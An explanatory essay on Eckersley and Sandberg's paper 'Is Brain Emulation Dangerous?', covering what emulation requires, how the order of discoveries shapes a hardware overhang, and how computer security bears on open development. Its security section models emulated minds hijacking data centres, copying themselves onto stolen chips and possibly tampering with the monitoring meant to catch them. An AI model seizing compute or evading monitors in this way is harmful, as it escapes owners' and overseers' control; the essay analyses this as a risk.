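# Eckersley and Sandberg's "Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?"

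## What the paper asks and what brain emulation requires

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in detail and running a software model of it that behaves as the original would. Nobody has yet done this for any animal, including humans. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Peter Eckersley, who worked on computer security, and Anders Sandberg, who worked on the science of emulation, asked whether the technology has foreseeable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether any policy could make it safer. They answered that the danger probably depends on the order in which the enabling research arrives, and also seems to depend on whether people can defend computers against attackers. They tentatively favour developing the technology in the open. They claim only a "non-zero chance" that emulation will happen during the next century.

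### What it takes to emulate a brain

The usual starting point is a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which people in the field call the roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, use "emulation" more strictly than "simulation". A simulation gets the outward results right. An emulation gets them right for the same internal reasons. In their notation a system has a state x that changes under some dynamics f in response to inputs I, and a function g turns the state into outputs O:

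x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with dynamics F, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if F = f as well, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken literally, this is too strict for brains, which are noisy and very likely chaotic, so even a very accurate model would diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might have done.

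Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

Building an emulation takes a scan, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, and enough computing power to run the model.

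The scan has to capture which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. A map of these connections is called a connectome. Present methods require a dead brain. Researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph each one under an electron microscope and use software to trace the neurons from section to section. Most experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the roadmap thought a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres would be enough.

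A scan records the brain at a single moment, though, so emulation also requires neuroscience to supply the rules by which each part responds to its inputs and changes with experience. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares the scan to the learned weights of an artificial neural network, which are useless without the rules for running the network, just as the rules are useless without the weights.

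Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that brain emulation does not require understanding the whole system. A database of the low-level parts, plus the local rules that update them from moment to moment, should be enough, so researchers could in principle run a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom add that researchers would need some understanding of function to tell which data matter and to check whether the model works. Even so, the hypothesis allows for people running brains that they do not understand, and one of Eckersley and Sandberg's conclusions addresses that possibility.

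The computing power required is hard to estimate because it depends on how detailed the model must be. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. Most of the workshop participants guessed that emulation would require a level from 4 to 6. These range from networks of spiking neurons to models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. The corresponding estimates of processing demand range from about 10^18 to about 10^25 operations per second, a factor of ten million. All of this assumes "scale separation", meaning that at some level, finer detail stops making a difference to what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if there is no such level.

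Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, reduces the requirements to a rule about dates. Given a project that can pay for it, emulation arrives when the slowest ingredient does:

T(emulation) = max[T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience)]

Any of the three could be the slowest. According to the roadmap, most of the component technologies can advance independently, and different forces drive them. The mass market pays for faster computers. Microscopy and computational neuroscience depend on research grants, and a few necessary steps, such as inferring a synapse's function from its image, have almost no funding outside emulation research. The technologies could therefore mature in different orders, so it makes sense to ask which order would be safest.

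### How an emulation differs from a person

If the process works, it produces software that is a person's mind, or at least behaves like one. Whoever controls the computer can copy, speed up, pause, edit or erase the software.

Copying is the property that has most interested economists. It takes decades to raise and train a surgeon, but copying an emulated surgeon would take only as long as copying a large file. Speed depends on budget, because the computing power an emulation needs rises in proportion to how fast it runs. The hardware that runs a thousand emulations at human speed could instead run one emulation a thousand times faster, at least until the work can no longer be divided efficiently among processors. Pausing and backing up are trivial for software. Editing is harder because it requires knowing what a change will do, and the appeal of emulation is that people may be able to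 build one without that knowledge.

An intruder with access to the machine could erase an emulation without touching the hardware, or stop it by taking over the computing time it runs on (Eckersley and Sandberg call this "CPU cycles"). This is why a paper about neuroscience spends so much of its argument on computer security.

### The authors and the publication

Sandberg has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and had already co-written the roadmap. The roadmap left a gap for this paper to fill, because the 2007 workshop deliberately avoided the social and economic consequences of emulation. Eckersley came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation. According to the Internet Hall of Fame, he joined in 2006, stayed for twelve years and became its chief computer scientist. EFF's *Peter Eckersley* credits him with projects including HTTPS Everywhere,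 Certbot and Let's Encrypt, free tools that helped make encrypted web traffic normal. In *About Peter Eckersley*, he also mentions a doctorate in computer science and law, and later work on AI safety. Because the paper is a joint one, attributing its security argument and preference for open source code to him would be a guess.

The paper was the last of eight articles in *Brain Emulation and Connectomics*, a 2013 special issue of the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence. Randal Koene, who had taken part in the Oxford workshop, edited the issue with Diana Deca. Koene and Deca (2014) introduced the collection in *Whole Brain Emulation seeks to Implement a Mind and its General Intelligence*. Jeff Alstott also contributed an article on bottlenecks to emulation, and Kamil Muzyka one on the legal personhood of emulated humans. The issue is dated December 2013, but the publisher put it online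 on 25 April 2014, so some references give 2013 and others 2014.

"Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" has received little scholarly attention. Crossref, the registry of academic publications, lists eight citations. General readers are more likely to have met its arguments second-hand, because Wikipedia's article on mind uploading cites it nine times, mostly on whether society should speed up or slow down emulation.

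### What Eckersley and Sandberg conclude

Their abstract consists almost entirely of if-then statements, and their confidence varies from one to the next.

- If emulation comes sooner, it appears safer, because computers will be slower and the effects more gradual. They offer this "broadly speaking".
- If researchers scan brains before neuroscience fully understands them, emulation may also be safer, because more emulations will exist at the start. **They call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario.**
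- If owners can essentially enforce property rights in CPU cycles, emulation appears comparatively safe.
- If CPU cycles are easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states.
- If people can secure the computers that run emulations, open development (publishing the science and the source code) appears to make the technology safer.
- If computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may make it more dangerous.
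- Some arguments suggest that security is achievable. If so, it would be good policy to pursue emulation through open science and free software. **They put this forward only tentatively.**

All of these claims are comparative. "Safer" means safer than the alternative, so someone could accept every claim and still think emulation is a terrible idea.

The paper's one policy recommendation, openness, depends on the premise that computers can be kept secure, for which the abstract offers only "some arguments". The claims about timing don't depend on that premise, so a reader who thinks computers will always be easy to break into can reject the advice about openness and still agree that early emulation is better than late emulation.

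Eckersley and Sandberg reached these conclusions by comparing scenarios, without running an experiment or building a formal model. One early reader, who posted *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* on a science fiction project's forum, singled out a scenario titled "The Attacker Always Wins" as the disturbing one. Comparing scenarios can show that one order of events is better than another given a certain mechanism, but not how likely each scenario is or how large the difference would be. The list may also leave out the scenario that matters.

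Sandberg's Monte Carlo paper, written at about the same time, is a fair test of whether a formal model would have done better. He drew 100,000 random futures from probability distributions for hardware, scanning and neuroscience. Among the futures in which emulation arrived, half had it before 2064. He says that the distributions are largely his own guesses and that the output should be taken "with a great deal of salt", so the model is less rigorous than it looks. It also covers only when emulation arrives, not how much harm it does. The scenario method at least makes its premises explicit enough for other people to challenge, and some of them, such as how easily attackers can steal computing time, can be checked against evidence long before anyone emulates a brain.

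### Where the technology stands

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress in five organisms since the roadmap. They count 90 percent of a brain's neurons as a "whole brain," and no recording of activity in a living brain has reached that threshold at single-neuron resolution in any species.

| Organism | Wiring map | Recording of activity | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a roundworm | About ten complete connectomes | Roughly half of the neurons | Simulated worms with bodies that reproduce basic behaviours |
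| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Mostly single circuits, such as eye movement |
| Fruit fly | Complete adult connectomes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models that predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, 1% of the brain | Detailed patches of cortex with inferred wiring |
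| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex | Tiny areas, in clinical settings | Human-scale runs with simplified neurons, as tests of feasibility |

The roundworm has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Forty years later there is still no faithful emulation of it, so a connectome alone is not enough to build one. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models of all five organisms on ten dimensions, and no model did well on all of them.

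Eckersley and Sandberg estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring areas.

The short companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), identifies experimental data as the main barrier to brain emulation, ahead of hardware and algorithms. According to the full report, simulating a mouse brain with simple neuron models takes about 0.1 petaflops (10^14 operations per second), which a single modern graphics chip can supply. It also takes one or two terabytes of memory, and the chip has 288 gigabytes. Memory and the links between chips are therefore still problems, but they look like engineering problems. The data problem is worse. Microscopists can image dead tissue as slowly as they like, but recording from every neuron in a living mammal runs into physical limits. Researchers would therefore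 have to infer what neurons do from how they look, and nobody can do that reliably yet.

This finding deserves some caution because the summary is also a pitch to funders. It lists projects at different prices, and much of what it proposes to fund is data collection. The conclusion about hardware also assumes that simple neuron models are good enough. If an emulation must track the chemistry inside cells, computing power could become the bottleneck again.

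According to the summary, emulating brains of under a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, is possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at the low end. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish work, partly because AI now does much of the tracing. At that price, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than fish neurons.

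Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect whole brain emulation soon. One pointed to the EU's Human Brain Project (2013 to 2023), where some of the most ambitious work fell well short of its goals. The respondents thought emulations, if they come at all, would probably come in the distant future, after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of mental work), or both. But they also thought AI could speed up emulation, in which case emulations that come after general AI might not be far off.

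## How the order of discoveries changes the danger

Emulation has to wait for the slowest of its three ingredients, and the other two keep improving in the meantime. What people can do with the technology on its first day therefore depends on which ingredient comes last. Let K be the computing power available for emulation when the first one works, and C the computing power that one emulation needs to run at human speed. Then, as long as the work divides well among processors:

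number of emulations × speed = K / C

If K is far larger than C, there is a hardware overhang. Computing power has accumulated before the software that can use it exists, so the software spreads as soon as it arrives.

### Three possible last steps

If computing power comes last, researchers already have the scans and the rules for running them, and are waiting for a big enough machine. The first emulation takes nearly all the computing a large project can buy, so there are very few emulations, and they run at human speed or slower. In his Monte Carlo model, Sandberg gives each project a computing budget of between $1 million and $1 billion, so a million dollars at first buys at most one emulation, and possibly only a thousandth of one. Electricity may also be a limit. In most of the model's futures, an emulation needs more energy than a living brain uses, and in some it needs more than the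 whole world generates. The few emulations could copy different people, since the scans are ready. Society also gets plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals will already have shown that the method works.

If scanning comes last, the hardware and the rules for simulating a brain will already exist when the first person is scanned. That person can then run in as many copies, or as fast, as the spare hardware allows. Sandberg notes that a few brains might serve as templates for many emulations. A population of 10,000 could be copies of just three people, with the same loyalties and blind spots. Sandberg regards scanning as basically engineering, and outsiders can watch the scanned volumes grow, so there would probably be some warning.

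Society gets the least warning if the neuroscience is solved last. Sandberg thinks the breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after society had seen no progress for so long that it decided the field wasn't worth watching. Spare hardware would then allow many emulations, or very fast ones, almost immediately. The number of different people emulated would depend on how many brain scans researchers had stored by then.

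### Why sooner may be safer

In the notation above, Eckersley and Sandberg prefer early emulation because K is smaller while computers are slow.

A 2026 estimate gives a sense of the scale. The pseudonymous writer djbinder, who posted *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, calculates that one emulation running at human speed would need about 20,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, with a range from 10,000 to 40,000. Most of those chips are there for their memory, which has to hold the state of every synapse. The forecast that djbinder uses puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If every one of them ran emulations, the maximum would be

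40,000,000 / 20,000 = 2,000 emulations

and each would cost about $40,000 an hour. With 1 percent of the chips there could be 20.

Now suppose that scanning and neuroscience take another 20 years, and assume for illustration that computing capacity doubles every two years. Ten doublings multiply capacity by 1,024, so the maximum on the day emulation arrives is about two million. If the growth came entirely from cheaper computing, the hourly cost would fall to about $39, well below the $200 that djbinder assumes for a senior office worker. Emulation would be too expensive for most practical uses if it arrived in 2026, but on these assumptions employers could start using it in the first week if it arrived in 2046.

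The extra hardware might speed up emulations less than people expect. According to djbinder, the chips have to synchronise with each other after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, which limits an emulation to about five times human speed with current connections between chips. Adding chips would mostly increase the number of emulations.

The calendar date is only a stand-in for K / C, though. An early breakthrough can come with a large overhang if the brain takes little computing power to run. In Sandberg's model, emulation tends to arrive earlier when scanning or neuroscience comes last than when hardware does, and those are the cases with large overhangs. So I would narrow "sooner is safer" to the claim that, for a brain of given complexity, once the hardware is good enough, each further year of waiting for the scans or the neuroscience makes the start more abrupt. Slower progress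 in chips would make the start more gradual, as would faster progress in neuroscience.

Some people have wanted the overhang. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagines a race to build advanced AI in which one side has a four-year lead. If that side gets emulation first and has enough hardware to run its researchers at a thousand times human speed, the four years become 4,000 years to design safety measures. This would work only if the leader spent the time on safety and the hardware could deliver that speed, since at five times human speed the four years become only 20.

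Eckersley and Sandberg's condition about secure CPU cycles also implies a case for waiting. If computers are insecure now but engineers can fix them over the next two decades, early emulations would run on the machines least able to protect them. Anyone deciding when to start would then have to weigh the benefit of a gradual start against the benefit of more secure computers.

### Why scanning early is the weaker claim

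The other timing claim, about scanning brains before researchers fully understand them, depends on the first emulations being copied from more people. Those people's scans would most likely come from an archive built up over years when nobody could run them. Once the neuroscience was good enough, all of them could be run. If the neuroscience came first, the first successful scan would become the template for every emulation. A population copied from hundreds of people is presumably harder for one person or faction to dominate than one copied from a single volunteer.

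This claim is in tension with the preference for a gradual start. Scans only accumulate in an archive if neuroscience comes last, and that order also gives the least warning and a potentially enormous overhang. Whether the variety is worth the shock depends on which danger is bigger, a takeover by a small group or a disruption too fast for anyone to manage. That is a good reason to treat the claim as tentative, as Eckersley and Sandberg do.

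A large archive may also be too expensive to build. Djbinder estimates that scanning one human brain today would cost on the order of $100 billion with electron microscopes. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, might lower that to about $4 billion with better optics. At either price, an archive would hold only a handful of brains, so emulation would start with a few templates.

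Stored scans might also be useless. Scanning destroys the brain, so if researchers later learn that they needed a molecular marker they didn't record, they can't scan it again. Djbinder regards this as the core risk in developing a scanning method, and would want at least one complete mouse brain scanned and tested before anyone tries a human. Neuroscientists are more likely to record the wrong things if they scan when they understand less. The claim holds only if scanning becomes both cheap and thorough well before neuroscience catches up.

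### Which order the world is in

Sandberg's model produces two different results for what comes last, depending on which historical computing data he uses to project the future.

| | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware comes last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning comes last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience comes last | 35% | 51% |
| Futures in which hardware never suffices | 20% | 51% |
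| Median arrival, where emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 |

The most common bottleneck changes from hardware to neuroscience when one data set is swapped for the other, so the model can't establish which will come last. Scanning rarely comes last with either data set, partly because the model is built on the assumption that scanning takes about a decade once serious work begins, while neuroscience is given a much wider spread.

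The model is more useful for showing how large an overhang could get. In the most common results for futures limited by scanning or neuroscience, a million dollars buys fewer than a thousand emulations when emulation first arrives. But the figure reaches several billion in a quarter of cases, and 10^16 in a tenth. The extreme cases combine an unexpectedly simple brain with a late breakthrough, and Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible they are.

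Current evidence suggests that neuroscience will come last. The chips for at least one emulation already exist, if djbinder's estimate is right. Scanning is improving quickly. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes protein labels that make each neuron light up in its own colour, and an AI tool from Google that proofreads 67,200 cubic microns of traced tissue an hour. But researchers lack data on what living neurons do, a shortage that the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 identified as the main barrier.

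The roundworm shows how long that shortage can last. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was trying to collect such data from living worms, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if worm emulation were still an open problem in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012. According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025), the problem is still open, and the volunteer project OpenWorm has made little progress towards a scientific simulation in ten years because it lacks the data.

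So the world may be heading for the order of discoveries that gives the least warning. Two things could change that. The first is that an emulation may have to track the chemicals inside each cell. At the roadmap's upper figure of 10^25 operations per second, this would take nearly 4,000 times the combined capacity of all 40 million chips, and hardware would again be the last requirement to be met.

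The other is the sequence in which animals are emulated. Schons's optimistic guess is a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. His estimates are very uncertain, and the human one could take another 20 to 50 years. A decade between mouse and human emulations would give a lot of warning. That gap would shrink if solving the neuroscience for one mammal solved most of it for all of them, but nobody knows yet whether it would.

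### The spinoff objection

Faster emulation research may also produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows working principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. The argument so far leaves out this possibility. Salamon points out that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience all speed up brain-like AI as well as emulation. If brain-like AI arrives before emulation, the world gets a powerful system without the human motives that made emulation attractive. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours cites Nick Bostrom's argument that neuromorphic AI would be less safe than other kinds.

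Opinion among people who worry about this has moved back and forth. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit were much less enthusiastic. They put the probability that neuromorphic AI would come before emulation at 85 percent, and they leaned, by a very narrow margin, towards the view that accelerating emulation would increase the risk from AI. The tiebreaker was that the research would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner. According to the workshop's own report, the exercise had many shortcomings, so the narrow margin is weak evidence.

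Sandberg has been less worried about spinoffs. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* recounts a discussion in which he and Randal Koene concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much, because people might build an emulation without learning the brain's algorithms. In 2023 he co-hosted a workshop on whether to speed up emulation. The announcement, Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, acknowledged the spinoff concern and said that no consensus had developed. However, many people had come to expect AGI sooner.

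*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 forum post, makes the strongest general form of the objection. Its author would welcome a finished emulation, because a mind with human values might help humanity deal with dangerous AI. But the author expects researchers to achieve partial brain emulation first, which reproduces some of the brain's abilities but not a whole person. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count. AI companies could use such partial emulations long before anyone could emulate a whole person. On this view, the research does harm until it fully succeeds, which it probably won't.

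Contrary to the hope expressed in the roadmap, the author thinks a project could not copy the brain without understanding it. A team that can copy a whole brain could copy a piece of cortex earlier, and it would need partial models to test its methods anyway. Filling the gaps with machine learning makes matters worse, because it is easier to train a component to be useful than to train it to be human. Leaving out long-term learning would avoid the dangerous knowledge, but the resulting mind would stay accurate for only about a minute, and the author doubts it would be more useful than a language model.

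The main reply concerns connectomes and was partly made in advance. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, divides the brain into parts that learn, such as the cortex, and parts that supply innate drives, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. A wiring map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned and gives only indirect information about the learning algorithm, which is what an AI company would want. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of peculiar circuits with specific jobs, and a wiring map would greatly help researchers understand them. Byrnes wants that knowledge before anyone has brain-like AI, because it might show how to give such a system something like compassion.

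Byrnes also argues for early scanning on grounds that don't depend on a large first population. He expects that the understanding needed for emulation will produce brain-like AI first. But if complete human connectomes are already on a hard drive by then, the two might be "close to a tie". Without the connectomes, emulation would be years behind.

In the discussion under the 2026 post, Byrnes agreed with its main point about projects that aim at complete human emulations, and defended only connectomics. The post's author conceded that the argument doesn't mainly address projects that stop at wiring maps. They still disagreed about whether to risk speeding up AI. Byrnes would accept a small chance of doing so in return for knowledge that could make AI safer. The author has seen AI researchers propose that trade-off before, thinks the results were bad, and no longer trusts funders to tell good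 cases from bad ones.

Djbinder estimated that the spinoff from a $100 million investment would bring advanced AI forward by about 0.8 of a day, with low and high estimates of 0.2 and 4 days. Neuroscience accounts for perhaps 3 percent of progress in AI, and $100 million is about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant kind of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21 percent of a year, or about 0.8 of a day. These figures are rough and come from an appendix that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mostly wrote.

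For a single grant of that size, I find this fairly reassuring. But it doesn't answer the case for net harm, because the estimate is based on every dollar advancing AI by the same amount. The post's author expects that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far because the field hasn't got very far, and that a project close to succeeding would contribute a great deal. Such a project would cost tens of billions of dollars. Even if the effect only grew in proportion to spending, $10 billion would bring AI forward by about 80 days, and whether it would stay in proportion is the point in dispute. Wiring maps look reasonable to fund, but a crash programme to build a human emulation is much harder to defend.

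### If advanced AI comes first

Much of this argument assumes that emulation could arrive before AGI. Djbinder thinks there is almost no chance of that, and expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten. Even with AGI's help, a human emulation would take at least another year or so. Laboratory neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, researchers would have to test the method on mice, and preparing and scanning a human brain would take months more.

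That weakens the timing claims. The case for early emulation depends on slow computers, but companies are already building huge numbers of chips for AI. If emulation came after AGI, a very large stock of hardware would already exist, though most of it would be in use. By djbinder's estimate, the 20,000 chips that run one emulated person could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a current leading AI model, so few owners would have a commercial reason to switch to emulation. Its arrival might be a small event because AI would already have transformed the world.

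The order of discoveries also changes the case for speeding up emulation research. One objection 80,000 Hours lists is that developing emulation first would mean two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and another to more capable AI. If AI comes first anyway, emulation research can't prevent the AI transition and can do little to shorten the wait for emulation afterwards. Djbinder estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would bring emulation forward by about a week, because AI would redo most of the work faster. The objection that spinoffs from brain research could accelerate AI applies in full before AGI exists, but weakens afterwards because there is less left to accelerate.

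The order of discoveries would matter a great deal again if governments paused AI development partway and waited for emulation instead. Djbinder gives about a 1 percent chance to a future in which they manage such a pause and emulations are useful enough to justify it. The pause would leave millions of AI chips underused and available when the first emulation ran.

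## Computer security and the case for open development

Spare computing power limits how many emulations can run, and computer security affects who runs them. If owners can't keep intruders out, the chips go to whoever is best at breaking in rather than whoever pays for them. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore treat the danger of emulation as depending partly on how well people can defend computers against attack.

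Someone who breaks into a server today can steal data or hold it to ransom. On a server that runs emulations, the same intrusion could amount to murder or kidnapping. A person might never find out that a copy of them had been put to work elsewhere. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes an earlier warning from Sandberg that emulated people would depend on "hardware they might not have causal control over". The intruder may have no interest in the victim and only want the computing time.

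### How theft could feed on itself

An emulation that stole a thousand computers could fill them with copies of itself, while a human thief would still be one person. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley told the grant-making organisation that a thousandfold increase in an emulation's resources could increase its capacity a thousandfold. The copies would need less managing than a human workforce because they would share a goal.

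Suppose one emulated hacker breaks into a data centre and takes enough machines to run a second copy. Both copies, equally skilled, then look for more machines. If each copy needs a week to capture enough for one more, there are 2^t copies after t weeks. After 11 weeks there are 2,048, slightly more than the 2,000 emulations that all the world's AI chips could run, according to djbinder's 2026 figures.

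The weekly doubling is only an illustration, and owners would fight back. Let s be the rate at which each copy captures room for new ones, and r the rate at which defenders shut stolen copies down. Then:

N(t) = N(0) × e^((s − r)t)

The stolen population grows if s is larger than r and dies out if s is smaller, so computers don't have to be impregnable. Eckersley and Sandberg's condition is that property rights in CPU cycles be "essentially enforceable", and one workable reading of this is that owners can recover machines faster than thieves take them.

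Where owners can do that, each new copy of an emulation must earn more than its computing time costs. At djbinder's estimate of $40,000 an hour, almost no job would cover that. Even if computing were cheap, growth would slow as copies multiplied, because competition for the same work would lower what each one earns and demand for chips would raise the cost of running them. Theft removes this limit, so an emulation that no honest employer could afford might still be worth running on stolen machines.

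The first thieves would struggle to run a stolen emulation, though. Its 20,000 or so chips have to synchronise every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, so if they were scattered across the internet and each exchange took 30 milliseconds, the emulation would run 300 times slower than a person. A thief would have to take over a large part of a big data centre, and the owners would probably notice. If chips became a thousand times better, about 20 would be enough, and there would be far more places to hide. That is another reason to prefer early emulation, unless security improves faster than chips do.

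Carboncopies, a non-profit organisation that promotes emulation research, argues that anyone bent on destruction would "light up like a beacon on the map" because of the electricity they used and the hardware they bought. But someone who hijacks other people's computers doesn't need to buy hardware, and the owners pay for the electricity. Carboncopies acknowledges that such a person might operate from one of the world's few largest data centres, but says that people monitor those constantly. That helps only if the intruder can't tamper with the monitoring, which also runs on computers.

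### "The Attacker Always Wins"

The scenario with this title is the extreme case of the danger, in which no amount of effort keeps a skilled intruder out. In the notation above, s exceeds r whatever the owners do.

If CPU cycles are easy to steal, buying computing time is pointless because somebody will take it, and emulations that work for their computing time lose out to emulations that steal it. Governments can't rely on their own machines either. A state with ten times its rival's computing power in the morning might discover by evening that the rival's emulations are running on it. Eckersley and Sandberg expect easily stolen CPU cycles to make emulation more destabilising for geopolitics, which is plausible because each side would also have a reason to attack first.

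Taken literally, the title means that thieves can't keep what they steal, because the next attacker beats them too. Control of the machines would keep changing hands unless one side eliminated every rival or people disconnected the machines. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), Eckersley said it was good design practice to have redundant "air-gapped" versions of critical systems, with no network connection. An emulation on such a machine would be fairly safe from strangers, but it couldn't do most jobs and would have no protection from whoever controlled the building.

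Attacks could also come from non-human AI. The forum post *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* includes the observation that a highly competent non-human AI would probably find it relatively easy to hack or enslave an emulated human. If advanced AI arrives before emulations, as now looks likely, the first emulations will have to run on computers that can withstand its attacks.

### Open or closed development

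Eckersley and Sandberg think that computer security reverses the effect of openness. There are four cases:

| | Open development | Closed development |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure computers** | Many groups can run emulations, but each must pay for its computing time | One company or state can keep the technology to itself |
| **Insecure computers** | Anyone who can steal computing time can fill it with emulations | Fewer people have the software, until somebody steals it |

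If computers are secure, the main worry is that a small group will monopolise the technology. Good security makes this worse under closed development, because it also protects the monopolist's secrets. Publication lets other groups catch up, while the price of computing time stops any of them from growing explosively. Outsiders can also check published code for hidden controls that would give its maker power over everyone who runs on it. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that private AI development at large companies similarly risks concentrating power, and that openness might reduce that risk, though people would have to weigh it against any downsides.

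If computers are insecure, publishing emulation code gives people who hijack them something to run. Closed development limits how many people can do this, but only for a while, because secret code is also easy to steal from insecure computers. The most capable hackers, who probably work for states, would get it first. The difference between open and closed development is therefore smaller in this case than it looks.

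The table treats openness as all or nothing, but running an emulation takes both a simulator and a scan of somebody's brain. Open science and free software don't require publishing the scans. As long as a human scan costs billions of dollars, a thief with free simulator code has no scan to run on it, so guarding the scans may matter more than guarding the code.

One risk of shared code is a security monoculture, in which everyone relies on the same system. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that it was an open question whether a monoculture is more vulnerable than a diverse population. A well-funded monoculture can be very hard to break into, but one successful break-in compromises everything. A population of emulations copied from three people would have the same problem.

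### Whether computers can be made secure

The case for openness rests on the hope that people can make computers secure. Eckersley's own remarks show how someone could hold that hope while thinking poorly of existing computers. According to Open Philanthropy's notes from May 2015, he thought that it was technically feasible to build systems encrypted at every level, but that nobody did so in practice because they were less convenient to work with. Cloud companies, for example, often encrypted data in transit but processed it unencrypted. If he was right, much of the insecurity comes from choices about cost and convenience, which people could make differently.

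By August he was discussing security research that might take decades, and he told Open Philanthropy that engineers would have to rebuild existing hardware from the ground up. One reason was side channels, which let an attacker learn secrets from how long a device takes to run code, how much power it draws or what radio signals it emits. Designers have sacrificed protection against this for efficiency. Another reason was that computers contain many smaller computers designed in the 1980s and 1990s, which nobody has rigorously re-engineered to withstand modern attacks. His example was the baseband chips in mobile phones, which had well-documented bugs that let attackers seize a device remotely. He knew of no credible plan to make them secure.

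Eckersley wanted researchers to identify the hardware that the most important AI systems would use and start securing it in advance. Companies had little incentive to do this, because they rewarded researchers for being first. His argument therefore supports the claim that computers can be made secure, but not the claim that anyone will secure them before emulation arrives.

### Protecting the person instead of the machine

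Sandberg suggested giving emulated people legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, perhaps with encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant chips. Chomanski objects that the officials enforcing such rules would be as fallible and self-interested as the people they restrain. He proposes competing protection agencies, which emulations would pay and could leave if the service was bad. But leaving is harder for software than for a person, because the old host may keep a copy. Agencies also can't protect their clients if attackers can always defeat their security.

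The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *Secure homes for digital people*, described how cryptography could reduce the need to trust the host. The emulated person lives in a virtual "home", a program that controls what reaches their senses. The person then has the combined program obfuscated, which means scrambling it so that it still works but outsiders can't usefully read or alter its contents. At each step the scrambled program:

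1. checks that the person's stored state carries the program's secret signature;
2. decrypts the state;
3. uses the new input to compute the person's next state and response;
4. encrypts and signs the new state before returning it to the host.

The person's mind looks like noise to the host, and any state the host has altered won't run. But the host can still save a snapshot and restart the person from that point a billion times, trying different approaches until one persuades them to do what it wants. To prevent this, Christiano adds a small trusted device with a counter, k. The device signs each input together with the current value of k, then raises k by one. The home accepts an input only if the signed number matches its own current step, so nobody can run the same moment twice with different inputs. He also sketches a version that replaces the trusted device with a quantum computer,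 and gives at least 85 percent odds that the idea could work.

With the obfuscation methods of 2021, the program would run roughly ten billion times slower, according to Christiano's *Secure homes for digital people*. Obfuscating only a small controller, and doing most of the work with faster encrypted computation, might reduce the slowdown to a factor of two, though 10 or 10,000 is also plausible. If an unprotected emulation needs 20,000 chips, a protected one would need 40,000 at a factor of two and 200 million at a factor of 10,000, which is five times the 2026 world supply. Christiano expects most digital people would never use the scheme.

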